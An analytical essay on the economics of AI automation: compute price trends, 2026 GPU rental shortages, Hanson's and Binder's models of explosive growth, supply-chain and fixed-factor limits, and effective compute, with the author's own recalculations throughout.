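In 2025 buyers paid about $26,000 for an H100, a widely used Nvidia GPU. The price of computation is what a buyer pays for a given amount of calculating speed, or for an hour's use of it. AI companies charge for their models' output by the token, a piece of text about three-quarters of a word long. The cost of an hour of human-level work is the cost of running enough hardware, with good enough software, to do what a person does in an hour. Most jobs have no market for such hours, so economists must estimate this cost.

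Hanson's P is the purchase price of a fixed amount of computing capacity, measured in general output. Chip prices are a poor guide to P because chips also get faster. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI hardware, calculates that Nvidia's GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much as the P100 did in 2016, after inflation, but is roughly 200 times as fast, which makes computation 37 times cheaper.

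In Hanson's simplest model, one unit of hardware does one person's work, so P is also the cost of a machine worker. In practice, better software can lower that cost even when P stays the same.

Hanson puts "price" in quotation marks and says he means cost. For AI chips the two differ widely. Nvidia (2026) reported a gross margin of 74.8% for the quarter to October 2026, so producing $100 worth of goods cost it about $25, before research and other operating expenses. Investors respond to the price, so it determines when machine workers become worth buying. A constant margin doesn't affect growth rates, because price and cost then fall at the same rate. If competition removed the margin, the price would drop once, to about a quarter of its level, which equals four years of decline at Hanson's halving rate (own calculation).

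### Hanson's two-year halving and the data

Epoch AI estimated that the computing performance per dollar of AI chips sold from 2023 to 2025 rose by 49% a year, so the price of computation halved every 1.7 years. The estimate covers 24 kinds of chip and gives more weight to those on which buyers spent more. The 90% confidence interval for the halving time runs from 1.4 to 2.3 years, so Hanson's assumption of two years fits the data well. The comparison between the P100 and the GB300 covers about nine years and also gives a halving time of 1.7 years (own calculation).

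Estimates from a few years ago showed slower price declines. Erdil and Besiroglu used a halving time of about 2.5 years from Epoch AI's *Trends in GPU price performance*, which also lists an earlier estimate of 2.3 years for ordinary computer processors.

The recent average combines two very different growth rates. Performance per dollar grew by only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which includes the GB300. Three years of data with one such jump are weak evidence about how fast performance per dollar will grow over the next ten years.

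Epoch also uses the peak speed on a chip's specification sheet and the price of the chip without its server. For chips Google and Amazon design for themselves, it uses what the companies pay their manufacturers, which makes those chips look cheaper than they would be for an outside buyer. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025), a similar chart, leaves out the cost of electricity, cooling and infrastructure.

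### Rising rents in 2026

Epoch's series ends in December 2025, and the cost of renting chips rose sharply in the following months. According to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026), the rent for an H100 on a one-year contract rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. Most people in the industry had expected it to fall as Blackwell chips arrived.

SemiAnalysis, which also helps customers find chips to rent, attributes the rise mainly to demand for AI agents and for generated images and video. Supply tightened as well. Some kinds of memory cost four or five times as much as a year earlier, and server makers raised their prices by more than their own costs had risen. Some operators then delayed or abandoned new data centres, which made the shortage worse.

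Rents kept rising after March. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* reports that rents had risen since January by 35% for the H100, 120% for the newer B200 and 160% for the H200. By late November, EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) put the B200 at $9.52 an hour and the B300 at $10.85. Measures differ, though. For mid-October, EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) gives $2.74 for an H100 in transactions and $3.53 in advertised offers.

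At $2.74 an hour, a year's rent comes to $24,000, nearly the price of the chip in 2025 (own calculation), although the rent also pays for the server, building and electricity. Hanson's model assumes an unlimited supply of hardware at price P, so it cannot represent such a shortage. Bontadini and colleagues use the falling price of AI services to estimate how fast AI capital gets cheaper, reasoning that both prices fall at the same rate in a competitive equilibrium. During a shortage, the two rates can differ.

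In Hanson's model, if a shortage kept hardware at twice its trend price, firms would start building machine workers about 1.8 years later, but the economy would eventually grow just as fast (own calculation). Long-run growth would be slower only if the shortage also made prices fall more slowly.

### Why tokens got cheaper while chips got dearer

Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, said in November 2026 that token prices had fallen nearly 60% since May, according to Observer's *Even Nvidia’s Rivals Are Buying Jensen Huang’s Rubin Chips* (2026). She also said that the rent for a B300 had risen more than 60% since its introduction, and that some customers had renewed contracts for older chips at twice the original rate.

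If a chip's rent rises by 60% while the price of a token falls by 60%, the chip has to produce four times as many tokens an hour for revenue to keep up with rent (own calculation). Better software and smaller models can make this possible on the same hardware. Token prices can also fall because AI companies accept lower profits.

Longer series give different estimates of how fast tokens get cheaper. Across 21 model releases, Bontadini and colleagues found that the price of a million tokens from a leading model fell from $45 in March 2023 to $21 in March 2026. They estimate a trend decline of 24.5% a year, but the 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of 46% to a rise of 6%.

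They also adjust the price for the models' growing capability, which they say they do by dividing it by a capability score. With this adjustment, the price falls 38.5% a year, to about $8 in 2026. But the score rose by only about a third, so dividing by it would give a price of about $16 (own calculation), which makes the 38.5% figure doubtful.

*The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the price of reaching a given score on a benchmark, a standard test for AI models, falls much faster, by a factor of five to ten each year. The fall is faster because someone who needs only last year's performance can switch to a smaller, cheaper model, while the series by Bontadini and colleagues follows the leading models, which are often large and expensive.

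Using any of these figures for P in Hanson's formula changes the growth rate with machine workers (own calculation, except for the first row):

| Price used for P | How fast it falls | Growth with machine workers |
|---|---|---|
| Hanson's assumption | Halves every 2 years | 45% |
| Erdil and Besiroglu's estimate for hardware | Halves every 2.5 years | 37% |
| Epoch AI's estimate for 2023–2025 | Halves every 1.7 years | 51% |
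| Tokens from leading models | 24.5% a year | 37% |
| A fixed benchmark score | To a fifth every year | 193% |

The benchmark figure reflects better software and stronger competition as well as cheaper hardware, so it does not measure P. It would be closer to the cost of a machine worker if benchmarks tested whole jobs. Even then, competition could not lower prices indefinitely, because profit margins can only shrink so far.

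### What a machine worker can cost

The threshold that Erdil and Besiroglu calculate for explosive growth at constant hardware prices comes from a model that splits investment between machine workers and other capital. If c is the cost of a machine worker and s the fraction of output saved, long-run growth before wear is

g_Y = 0.54 × A × s / c^0.7

The exponent 0.7 is labour's, and 0.54 is 0.7^0.7 × 0.3^0.3, which comes from dividing investment in the best way. To find A, Erdil and Besiroglu used American data for 2019, when 180 million workers and $70 trillion of capital produced about $20 trillion. This gives about 2,340, so

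g_Y = 1,260 × s / c^0.7

Requiring growth of at least 30% a year turns this into their threshold:

c ≤ $150,000 × s^(10/7)

Saving twice as much doubles growth, and making machine workers ten times cheaper multiplies it by five. The formula leaves out depreciation, which Erdil and Besiroglu treat as small compared with growth of 30%. But AI hardware wears out or becomes obsolete quickly. If it lasts six years and other capital loses 5% of its value a year, the economy has to save about 43% more than the formula implies (own calculation).

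Erdil and Besiroglu's figure of $15,000 for hardware that matches one worker, at which saving 20% of output is enough for explosive growth, assumes software as efficient as the human brain. They take the brain's speed to be 10^15 operations per second, the best guess in a 2020 report by Joseph Carlsmith. At 10^16, a high-end estimate from the same report, the hardware would cost $150,000 per worker, and the economy would have to save all its output to grow explosively. With 20% saving, it would grow by only 6% a year before wear (own calculation). They conclude that explosive growth looks unlikely in this case at the prices of the time.

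The $15,000 seems too low even for their own inputs. They assume that an H100 has a peak speed of 4 × 10^15 operations per second, runs at 40% of that speed for three years, and costs $30,000 plus $30,000 for energy. The computation equivalent to one worker, at Carlsmith's best guess, would use 62% of such a chip and cost about $37,000. They seem to have counted three years of computation as one. At the corrected cost, the required saving rate rises from 20% to 38% (own calculation).

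Newer chips bring the cost back down. Epoch's data imply that a dollar spent on the GB300, which data centres are installing throughout 2026, buys about 1.4 × 10^12 bit-operations per second. An 8-bit operation counts as eight of these, so the dollar buys about 1.8 × 10^11 such operations, or 7 × 10^10 at 40% of peak speed. A machine worker that needs 10^15 operations per second therefore requires about $14,000 worth of chips. (The true figure may be higher, since a chip may reach its best speed in a format other than 8-bit.)

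| Calculation | Worker at 10^15 operations per second | Saving needed | Worker at 10^16 | Saving needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and Besiroglu, as printed | $15,000 | 20% | $150,000 | 100% |
| Their inputs, corrected (own calculation) | $37,000 | 38% | $370,000 | Impossible |
| GB300 chips only (own calculation) | $14,000 | 19% | $140,000 | 95% |

If the price of computation kept halving every 1.7 years, a worker at the higher estimate would cost $15,000 after about five and a half years (own calculation).

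The last row of the table counts only the chips. If servers, buildings and the power supply doubled the cost, the required saving rate at the lower estimate would rise from 19% to 31% (own calculation). But a machine can run day and night. If each machine worker did as much as four people working ordinary hours, the required rate would fall to about 7% (own calculation).

Physical work makes a larger difference. Erdil and Besiroglu put the price of an industrial robot, such as a spot welder, at about $100,000. The economy would have to save 83% of output if every machine worker needed one, or 55% if half of them did (own calculation). Mass production could make robots much cheaper, but at current prices a robot costs far more than the chips at the lower brain estimate.

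The calculation also assumes that buying hardware doesn't raise its price, which is hard to believe for purchases this large, given hardware rents in 2026.

Chip rents give a rough price for an hour of human-level thinking. Epoch's data imply that an H100 performs about 2 × 10^15 operations per second in 8-bit format, half of what Erdil and Besiroglu assume. At that speed, their corrected cost of $37,000 would double. If the chips run at 40% of peak speed, one worker at the lower brain estimate needs about 1.25 of them. At a rent of $2.74 an hour per chip, the hardware for one worker would cost about $3.40 an hour at the lower estimate and $34 at the higher one. A year of continuous use would cost $30,000 or $300,000, compared with the $78,000 that an extra American worker adds to output in Erdil and Besiroglu's data (own calculation).

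Hanson noted in 2001 that, on long-standing trends, hardware as powerful as the human brain would be cheap by about 2025. If the lower estimate is right, such hardware is already cheap, yet most office work still needs people, which suggests that the main obstacle to automating it is software, not the price of chips. If the higher estimate is right, hardware is still too expensive for most jobs.

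### When hardware gets cheaper through experience

So far the price of hardware has fallen at a rate set outside the model. In Hanson's learning-by-doing variant, it falls because the economy gains experience with computers:

A is proportional to (total output so far)^φ

P is proportional to (total use of computers so far)^(−ψ)

Total use means the number of computers in use, added up over time. When something grows at a steady rate, its running total eventually grows at the same rate. The two equations therefore become

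g_A = φ × g_Y

−g_P = ψ × g_M

Hanson's paper also has g_Y in the second equation, but his final result follows only if that term is g_M. With g_Y, the price of hardware in his example would fall by 3.8% a year instead of 35% (own calculation).

Spending on hardware grows as fast as output in the steady state, so g_M = g_Y − g_P. Substituting this into the second equation gives

−g_P = g_Y × ψ/(1 − ψ)

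The growth formula then becomes

g_Y = α × g_H / (1 − β − φ − γ/(1 − ψ))

Here α is the exponent on jobs that only people do, and γ is the exponent on everything that hardware does. Hanson chose φ = 0.23 and ψ = 0.89 because they reproduce his original example, with 4.3% growth and a hardware price that halves every two years. He then moved a small part of labour's exponent from people to machines:

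| Exponent on human jobs (α) | Exponent on hardware (γ) | Doubling time with learning by doing | Doubling time with a fixed price trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.02 | 16 years | 16 years |
| 0.241 | 0.029 | 13 months | 14 years |
| 0.24 | 0.03 | No steady growth | 14 years (own calculation) |

In the second row machines have taken over less than 4% of human work, as measured by its exponent. This is enough to make the economy grow more than ten times as fast. One more small step makes the denominator of the growth formula negative, so no steady rate exists and growth keeps accelerating. (With φ and ψ rounded as Hanson prints them, the formula gives 15 months instead of 13. So close to the limit, rounding matters.)

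The economy is so sensitive because cheaper hardware leads people to use more of it, and the added experience makes it cheaper still. With ψ = 0.89, this loop multiplies the effect of hardware's exponent by 1/(1 − 0.89), or about nine.

A ψ of 0.89 means that the price falls by 46% each time the total use of hardware doubles. Epoch's quarterly data allow a rough comparison, using the amount of computing capacity sold as a proxy for use. Between the end of 2023 and the end of 2025, the total capacity sold since the start of 2023 grew about 17-fold, or four doublings, while the price of computation fell by about 62%. The price therefore fell by 21% per doubling, which gives a ψ of 0.34. Counting chips sold before 2023 would raise the fall per doubling to perhaps 25% (own calculation).

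Hanson's value is so high because hardware spending in his steady state grows only as fast as the economy, so each doubling of experience must have a very large effect to explain a rapid fall in prices. In Epoch's data, yearly spending on AI chips rose fivefold, from $39 billion in 2023 to $196 billion in 2025 (own calculation), so a much weaker learning effect can explain a similar fall in prices.

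Even the lower rate may overstate the effect of learning. Prices also fall because of research that would have happened anyway, and two years of data are not enough to separate the effect of research from that of experience.

With ψ = 0.34, φ has to be about 0.38 for the model to reproduce growth of 4.3%. Growth then starts to accelerate when machines have taken over about 23% of human work, instead of 4% (own calculation). That is still long before full automation, but the economy no longer starts out close to the threshold.

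A lower ψ also means that the price of computation falls quickly only if spending on hardware grows quickly. If spending grew only as fast as an economy growing at 4.3% a year, experience alone would lower the price by about 2% a year, halving it in about 30 years (own calculation).

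## How fast machines can produce more machines

In Hanson's model, an economy can buy any amount of hardware at the going price. Real hardware comes from chip plants, which need electricity, buildings and other machines that must also be produced. If machines did all the work, the economy could grow no faster than this whole supply chain could reproduce itself.

### One good that makes itself

In a hypothetical economy with a single good that serves as material, machine and worker, making 100 units a year uses up 50 units as materials and requires 200 units of capital. That leaves a surplus of 50 units. If nobody consumes any of it, capital grows from 200 to 250 in the first year, so the economy grows by 25% a year and doubles in just over three years (own calculation).

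Let a be the amount used up per unit of output, b the capital needed per unit of yearly output, s the share of the surplus that people reinvest, and d the rate of wear. Then

growth rate = s × (1 − a)/b − d

The fraction (1 − a)/b is the number of machines that one machine can build in a year. In the linear models, this number is A and is taken as given, whereas here it is calculated from the inputs that production uses. With full reinvestment and 5% wear, growth is 20%. If people consume four-fifths of the surplus, the remaining 10 units only replace worn-out machines, and the economy does not grow. Running every machine for twice as many hours would halve b and, with full reinvestment and the same wear, raise growth to 45% (own calculation).

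### Chips and power

Input-output analysis does this accounting for many industries at once. Wassily Leontief developed it in the 1930s. Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, notes in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026) that Leontief's tables predicted America's steel needs for 1950 to within a couple of percentage points. Sandberg describes Leontief's dynamic version, in which

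final use = X(t) − A × X(t) − B × [X(t+1) − X(t)]

X(t) lists the output of each industry in year t. A and B are tables here and have nothing to do with technology. A gives the goods that each industry uses up per unit of output, and B gives the capital goods it needs per unit of yearly output. If the economy reinvests everything, final use is zero, so

X(t+1) = B⁻¹ × (I − A + B) × X(t)

I is the identity matrix, the matrix equivalent of the number 1, and B⁻¹ is the inverse of B. The formula in Sandberg's paper has a minus sign before the last B, which must be a mistake. In the economy with one good, the printed formula multiplies output by −0.75 each year instead of the correct 1.25.

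Suppose there are two industries, chips and power, and each builds its equipment from its own product. The rest of this example is the text's own calculation.

| Needed to produce one unit a year | Chips | Power |
|---|---|---|
| Chips used up | 0 | 0.4 |
| Power used up | 0.4 | 0 |
| Capital | 1 | 4 |

In one example, an economy makes 100 units of chips and 200 units of power a year. It uses up 80 units of chips to make power and 40 units of power to make chips. The remaining 20 units of chips increase the chip industry's capital of 100 by 20%, and the remaining 160 units of power increase the power industry's capital of 800 by 20%, so the whole economy grows by 20% a year.

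Most of the capital is in power stations, so they largely determine the growth rate. Halving the capital they need would raise growth from 20% to 37%, while halving the capital chip plants need would raise it only to 20.5%.

The economy can keep growing at 20% only if it makes twice as much power as chips. If it starts with 100 units of each, the formula turns every spare chip into more chip-making capital. Power output is falling by the fourth year and negative by the sixth, which is impossible. A real economy would have to build power stations first and leave some chip capacity idle.

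For the same reason, Sandberg's rule that the largest eigenvalue sets the growth rate can give the wrong answer. An eigenvalue is a factor by which all outputs can grow while staying in fixed proportions. The eigenvalues here are 1.2 and 2.05, but the larger one requires negative power output, so the highest growth rate this economy can sustain is 20%.

### Could an economy double in a month?

In a blog post, *The Labor-From-Factories Explosion*, Hanson writes that factories can usually double physical capital within a few weeks to a few months. The economy grows much more slowly because extra capital is of little use without extra workers. He argues that if factories could also make substitutes for almost all workers, the result would be an AK economy that could plausibly double every month or so.

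The post gives no data on factories. Hanson reaches a similar figure from history in IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*. He points out that farming and then industry each made growth 60 to 250 times faster, and writes that a third jump of that size would make the economy double in a week to a month. But dividing today's doubling time of 15 years by 60 to 250 gives about three weeks to three months (own calculation). Two past transitions are also weak evidence about a third.

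In the same article, he attributes a much smaller speed-up to the fast manufacture of workers, which he says could easily double or quadruple growth rates. The economy would then double every four to eight years (own calculation). The rest of the speed-up comes from falling computing costs and faster innovation.

National accounts also make a monthly doubling look unlikely with present methods. It would require capital to be worth only about six weeks of output, net of materials. In the 2019 US figures that Erdil and Besiroglu used, capital was worth three and a half years of output. If such an economy reinvested all its output, it would grow by about 29% a year before depreciation (own calculation). A single factory may well produce goods worth as much as its equipment within months, but much of that value comes from steel, parts and electricity bought from suppliers, who need capital too.

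The 29% figure is calculated for an economy that keeps its present mix of capital, including houses and shops. An economy that built mainly machines and factories could grow faster.

### An estimate from American industry

Binder (2026), in *The AI Industrial Explosion*, calculates how much faster. The study uses American input-output tables for 398 industries, together with official data on each industry's equipment, buildings, wear and spare capacity. Binder replaces all workers with robots and computers but leaves every other part of production as it was in 2017. He then looks for the mix of output that can grow fastest in fixed proportions, which means solving

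(I − A − D) × X = g × B × X

where D is the output needed to replace worn-out capital and g is the growth rate. The table shows how the result changes as he adds one assumption after another. The rates are continuous, so 69% means doubling every year.

| Assumption added | Plants run as they do now | Plants staffed around the clock | Plants never stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour is free | 61% | 85% | 138% |
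| Robots and computers cost money | 56% | 79% | 126% |
| Mining and energy need more capital | 51% | 70% | 120% |
| Building and delivery take time | 45% | 59% | 95% |
| People consume part of output | 23% | 32% | 57% |

Binder expects an automated economy to fall between the last two columns. His headline figure, a doubling about every year, therefore holds only if people reinvest all output. If they consume part of it, the doubling time is between 15 months and about two years, or three years if plants run as they do now (own calculation).

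Robots and computers make little difference because Binder assumes that they are cheap. In his figures, a robot body costs $30,000 and does work worth about $260,000 a year, so it pays for itself in six weeks. A server with eight GPUs costs $425,000, including its share of the data centre, and replaces more than a hundred office workers. Binder says that the server pays for itself in about a week, but on his figures it would take nearly three weeks (own calculation).

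If robots and computation cost ten times as much, growth would fall from 56% to 33% with plants running as they do now, and the doubling time would rise from 1.2 to 2.1 years. In his later article, Binder writes that a tenfold increase would not affect growth significantly, which seems inconsistent with these figures. The estimates he cites for the brain's computing power span four orders of magnitude, so a tenfold increase is not an extreme case.

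In the fast-growing economy, machinery would rise from today's 1% of output to 17%, and construction from 5% to 20%. Data centres would make up only 0.5%. As in the example with chips and power, heavy and slow-growing parts of the economy matter more for growth than chips do.

According to Binder, building enough capital for an economy four times as large would use up most of the remaining oil. He estimates that with plants staffed around the clock, and before accounting for delays, an economy running on fossil fuels would grow by 79% a year. The rate would be 50% on nuclear power and 45% on solar power and batteries at the costs he expects them to have in 2030.

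### How far to trust the estimate

Binder says his result agrees with other work that assumes full automation, including Davidson and Hadshar (2025) and Hanson's 2001 paper. The agreement with Hanson is largely a coincidence. Output in Hanson's example doubles every 18 months because hardware keeps getting cheaper, and would take 16 years to double if the hardware price stayed flat. Binder's result doesn't require the price to fall. Davidson commented on drafts of Binder's study, so Binder's estimate and Davidson and Hadshar's may not be fully independent.

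Binder's result differs from Hanson's flat-price case mainly because of returns to scale. In input-output tables, doubling the inputs always doubles the output, whereas Hanson assumed strongly diminishing returns. The tables cannot show which assumption is right, because they describe an economy at only one size.

They also average over very different products. Binder acknowledged in an online discussion that a shortage of advanced chips could be hidden inside a larger industry, and that he had not examined this in detail. He doubts that chips would hold growth back for long, because they are a small part of the capital needed and the economy could start many chip plants at once.

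Binder measures growth in physical output and does not try to convert it into GDP, because an industrial explosion would drastically change the prices needed for the conversion. If people spend most of their income on things that machines cannot supply, steel and electricity production could double every year while measured GDP grew much more slowly.

A commenter who shared *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (Moorhouse, 2026), a podcast interview with Binder, wrote that Binder's work shows an industrial explosion is possible but provides very little information about how likely it is. That seems right, since the explosion depends on full automation, which Binder assumes. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The limits to explosive growth* also expects AI to speed up growth, but by orders of magnitude less than theorists of explosive growth predict, and it questions the endogenous growth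 models behind their forecasts. Binder's estimate avoids one weakness of those models because it doesn't require new ideas, but it still requires machines that can do every job in the supply chain.

He does allow for some human work. If people still had to do one task in 20, he argues, production could grow 20-fold before it ran short of workers, because everyone else could move to that task. At one doubling a year, growth on that scale would take a little over four years (own calculation). The argument also requires people who move from other jobs, such as accounting, to be good at the remaining task.

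### Starting from today's economy

The estimates above describe an economy that already has the right mix of industries. In *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2*, Binder starts from the present American mix and has a planner choose what to build, while consumption stays at today's level. He uses the output of utilities, mainly electricity, to measure the economy's size. The table shows how many years the economy takes to grow, excluding construction delays.

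| Output of utilities | Plants run as they do now | Plants staffed around the clock |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times today's | 4.3 years | 2.4 years |
| 4 times | 6.2 years | 3.8 years |
| 8 times | 7.7 years | 4.9 years |

Utilities grow slowly because they are already a large industry and need a lot of capital. Machinery and metals double within months, since today's economy makes so little of them compared with what fast growth would require. Repurposing existing buildings and equipment would save a few months at most, because people still need most of them and much of the rest is housing.

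With plants staffed around the clock, half of output saved and a half-year wait for new capital, utilities take 4.3 years to double and 2.3 more to double again. It is optimistic to assume a planner who knows exactly what to build. Binder notes that investors may also take time to react, though an economy that had already begun to automate would have a head start.

### Could better methods shorten it to weeks?

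American factories use a lot of expensive equipment to save labour, which makes little sense once labour is cheap. Binder makes this point in *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 3* and calculates that the fastest possible growth rate with free labour has more than halved since 1947. A steel mill of that time employed more people but used less capital per ton.

Binder therefore lets each industry use the cheapest method from any of five years between 1947 and 2017. He also removes offices, driver's cabs and other things that only human workers need, brings badly run plants closer to the standard of the best, and allows cheaper equipment that wears out sooner. Together these changes raise growth to between 169% and 184% a year, a doubling time of about four and a half to five months. The figure is uncertain, as he says, because many goods have changed too much since 1947 to compare.

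Even so, the economy would take several times as long to double as Hanson suggests. One of Binder's readers, an engineer, proposed making everything smaller, since many industrial processes run faster at a smaller scale. He roughly estimated that a machine shop at a fifth of normal size could copy itself in about five weeks. But ovens and electric motors do not speed up this way, and a machine shop is only a small part of an economy.

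Construction time is a more general obstacle. Suppose that capital would grow at the rate G if it were ready at once, but that new capital takes τ years to come into use. Then

growth in capital now = G × (capital τ years ago)

In steady growth at the rate g, capital was smaller by a factor of e^(−g×τ) when work began, so

g = G × e^(−g×τ)

The faster an economy grows, the more a given delay costs it (own calculation):

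| Doubling time without delay | With a 6-month delay | With a 1-year delay |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 3.4 months | 5.1 months |
| 12 months | 16 months | 19 months |
| 36 months | 40 months | 44 months |

Better machines speed up growth less and less once building them takes longer than the economy takes to double. For Hanson's economy to double every month, it would have to build and equip its factories within weeks.

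### The cost of hurrying

Input-output models treat time as the only cost of growing fast. *GATE* (2025), a growth model by Epoch AI, instead makes hardware more expensive when people want a lot of it at once. Let i be the hardware added in a year as a fraction of the existing stock. GATE's equation then implies

price paid / normal price = [(1 + k × i)^χ − 1] / (χ × k × i)

where k and χ determine how quickly costs rise. The model uses values of χ above 2, because chip plants take so long to build and the equipment inside them is so specialised. With k = 1 and χ = 3, chosen here for illustration, the price rises as follows (own calculation):

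| Hardware added in a year, relative to the stock | Price paid, relative to normal |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1 times |
| 30% | 1.3 times |
| 100% | 2.3 times |
| 300% | 7 times |

GATE assumes that 30% of hardware wears out or becomes obsolete each year, so the additions in the second row only keep the stock constant. Doubling the stock within a year requires additions of about 100%. That is little more than three times as much new hardware as keeping the stock constant requires, but it costs almost six times as much.

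Because i is measured relative to the existing stock, the penalty does not shrink as the industry grows. It slows growth permanently but does not stop it. GATE also penalises adding other capital quickly, though it treats hardware as harder to expand quickly. A planner decides how much to invest each year by weighing these costs against future consumption.

GATE does not trace which industries supply which, so it does not distinguish a shortage of power stations from a shortage of memory. Binder's model traces the whole supply chain but assumes that each industry can expand at a constant price.

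The evidence is mixed on which is closer to the truth. Between 2023 and 2025, yearly spending on AI chips rose fivefold while computation got cheaper, so technical progress more than offset any extra cost of expanding quickly. The jump in chip rents and memory prices in 2026 is what GATE would predict if demand grew faster than supply.

### Supply limits in 2026

Chipmakers cannot quickly expand production to meet such shortages. GATE cites construction times of 1.6 to 2.2 years before a new chip plant begins production. If demand doubled every year, it would grow to between three and almost five times its initial level in that time (own calculation). Ordinary factories usually take one to two years to build, although Binder notes that Tesla built its Shanghai factory in 168 days. He counts only about half the construction time as delay because builders spend the money gradually.

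The amount of electricity machine workers would need depends on how much computation the brain is estimated to do. A server in Binder's study draws about 12 kilowatts, so one gigawatt could run about 83,000 of them. Running at full speed, these would do the work of 11 million people under his central estimate of the brain's computation. Replacing the thinking of the roughly 160 million people who work in America would take about 15 gigawatts, or 150 if the brain does ten times as much computation. Another 100 million robots drawing a kilowatt each would add 100 gigawatts (own calculation). Most of the power in a fast-growing economy would go to making metals, machines and buildings.

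Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up* finds that the supply of high-precision reducers, a type of gearbox, limits humanoid robot production to roughly 500,000 a year, though most components could support much higher production. Makers produced about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025, and production had been doubling every six months. At that pace, they would reach the limit after two and a half years (own calculation).

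Epoch AI expects the limit to rise as suppliers respond. It would have to rise a long way to match Binder's second part, in which more than 20 million robots are at work about four years after full automation begins. With plants staffed around the clock, there are hundreds of millions by the eighth year.

### Land and other fixed factors

Chip plants, power stations and gearboxes are all things that an economy can make more of. Land is not, and neither are ore deposits or sunlight. Trammell and Korinek show how much such a fixed factor slows an automated economy. Write W for the fixed factor, λ for its share of income, and K for everything that machines can produce, including machine workers:

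Y = A × K^(1−λ) × W^λ

A is general technology again. Since W does not grow,

g_Y = g_A + (1 − λ) × g_K

In the long run capital grows as fast as output, so g_K can be replaced by g_Y. Moving both terms in g_Y to the left side gives λ × g_Y = g_A, and therefore

g_Y = g_A / λ

The growth rate equals the growth rate of technology divided by the fixed factor's share. If technology grows by 1% a year and the share is 5%, the growth rate is 20% a year, as in the earlier example with land.

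The exponents in Hanson's example leave 23% unassigned. If all of it is treated as a fixed factor and hardware prices stay flat, growth is 1%/0.23, or 4.3% a year. Hanson did not measure this 23%, but using it instead of 5% cuts growth by more than three-quarters.

These are long-run rates, and an economy could grow much faster for a while. Suppose that technology stands still, nothing wears out, people reinvest all output, and capital at first doubles every 12 months. As capital grows and the fixed factor does not, doubling takes longer (own calculation):

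| Capital has grown | Doubling time if the fixed share is 5% | If it is 23% |
|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | 13 months | 20 months |
| 1,000-fold | 17 months | 5 years |
| 1,000,000-fold | 2 years | 24 years |

Binder's assumption of constant returns is a good approximation for the first ten doublings with a 5% share, but it fails after the first few with Hanson's 23%.

In the formula, the fixed factor's share is constant, which is true only if the elasticity of substitution (σ) between that factor and all other inputs is 1. If σ is below 1, the share rises towards 100% as machines accumulate, and growth falls towards the rate of technological progress, here 1% a year.

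Trammell and Korinek doubt that such a hard limit will bind in the foreseeable future. They note that people use less than one five-thousandth as much energy as sunlight delivers to the earth's surface, and that rare-earth metals are common at low concentrations. At present growth rates, a 5,000-fold margin in energy would last for centuries. If energy use doubled every year, the margin would last just over 12 years (own calculation).

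Waste heat could become a problem earlier. GATE limits computation to what the most efficient possible chips could do with 1% of the solar energy the earth receives, because the energy computers use turns into heat. That limit equals the output of about 7 quadrillion H100s, but 1% of sunlight is only about 50 times current human energy use. If total energy use doubled every year, it would pass that level in less than six years (own calculation).

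## Hardware and software as separate inputs, in production and in research

Sunlight and land may limit how much hardware an economy can run, but hardware also needs software to do any work. The same processor can balance a company's accounts, design a drug or sit idle, depending on the program it runs. Models that simply add machine workers to human ones leave out this dependence, because in them every machine comes with the right software.

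An economy can get more machine workers by building more hardware or by finding software that needs less hardware per worker. Suppose a machine worker needs ten chips and a company owns 1,000, so it has 100 machine workers. If programmers cut the requirement to five chips, the company has 200 machine workers with the same chips. Copying software also costs almost nothing, so a single improvement can help every machine able to run it.

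### Effective compute

Effective compute is hardware multiplied by the efficiency of the software that runs on it. In the example, the company's effective compute doubled while its hardware stayed the same.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) defines software efficiency as the inverse of the computation needed to train a model to a fixed level of capability. The computation needed to reach the level of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, fell 700-fold by 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year (own calculation). Most of the estimates the paper collects for AI in general are between threefold and tenfold gains a year.

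Software has therefore improved much faster than hardware has become cheaper. In Hanson's simplest model, if software became three times as efficient every year and the hardware price still halved every two years, growth with machine workers would be about 164% a year instead of 45% (own calculation). The higher figure is probably too high, because the estimates of software progress measure the cost of training a model to a certain level, and the cost of running a machine worker may fall more slowly.

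Multiplying hardware by software efficiency also assumes that a better program helps equally at every scale. Cunningham and colleagues discuss evidence that gains have been larger for big training runs than for small ones. To show what could follow, they write down an extreme case:

capability = (the smaller of S and T) × T

S is software efficiency and T is the hardware used for training. With T at 100, raising S from 50 to 100 doubles capability, but raising S from 100 to 1,000 adds nothing unless T also rises.

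Hanson also tried separating software and human capital from other capital, and concluded that his main results still held. The exponents printed for this model don't match his verbal description of them, so this version gives no reliable growth rates.

### Computers that count twice

Growiec, Jabłońska and Parteka (2024), in *Hardware and Software*, build the whole production function on this distinction. They reason that producing anything takes a physical action and instructions for that action. Their "hardware" includes muscles as well as machines, and their "software" includes human thought as well as programs:

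Output = F(ζN + K, A(hN + ψχK))

The first input, ζN + K, is hardware. N is the number of people, ζ is the physical labour each can supply, and K is all physical capital, including computers. The second input is software. A is technological knowledge, h is people's average skill, χ is the share of computers in physical capital, and ψ measures how well programs perform.

People and machines are perfect substitutes within each input, but hardware and software are gross complements, with an elasticity of substitution (σ) below 1. A crane can replace the people who carry bricks and a program can replace the architect, but construction still needs both the physical work and the plan.

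If machines do all the physical work and people do all the thinking, ζ and χ are zero and the formula becomes F(K, AhN), which is Solow's model with capital and labour. Estimates of σ between capital and labour may be low because machines supplied the physical action and people supplied the instructions.

The following example uses a constant-elasticity function with σ = 0.5 and equal weights. It has 100 people who only think, and one unit of computers thinks as well as one person (own calculation):

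| Physical capital (K) | Output without computers | Output if 10% of capital is computers |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 105 |
| 10,000 | 198 | 1,982 |
| 1,000,000 | 200 | 182,000 |

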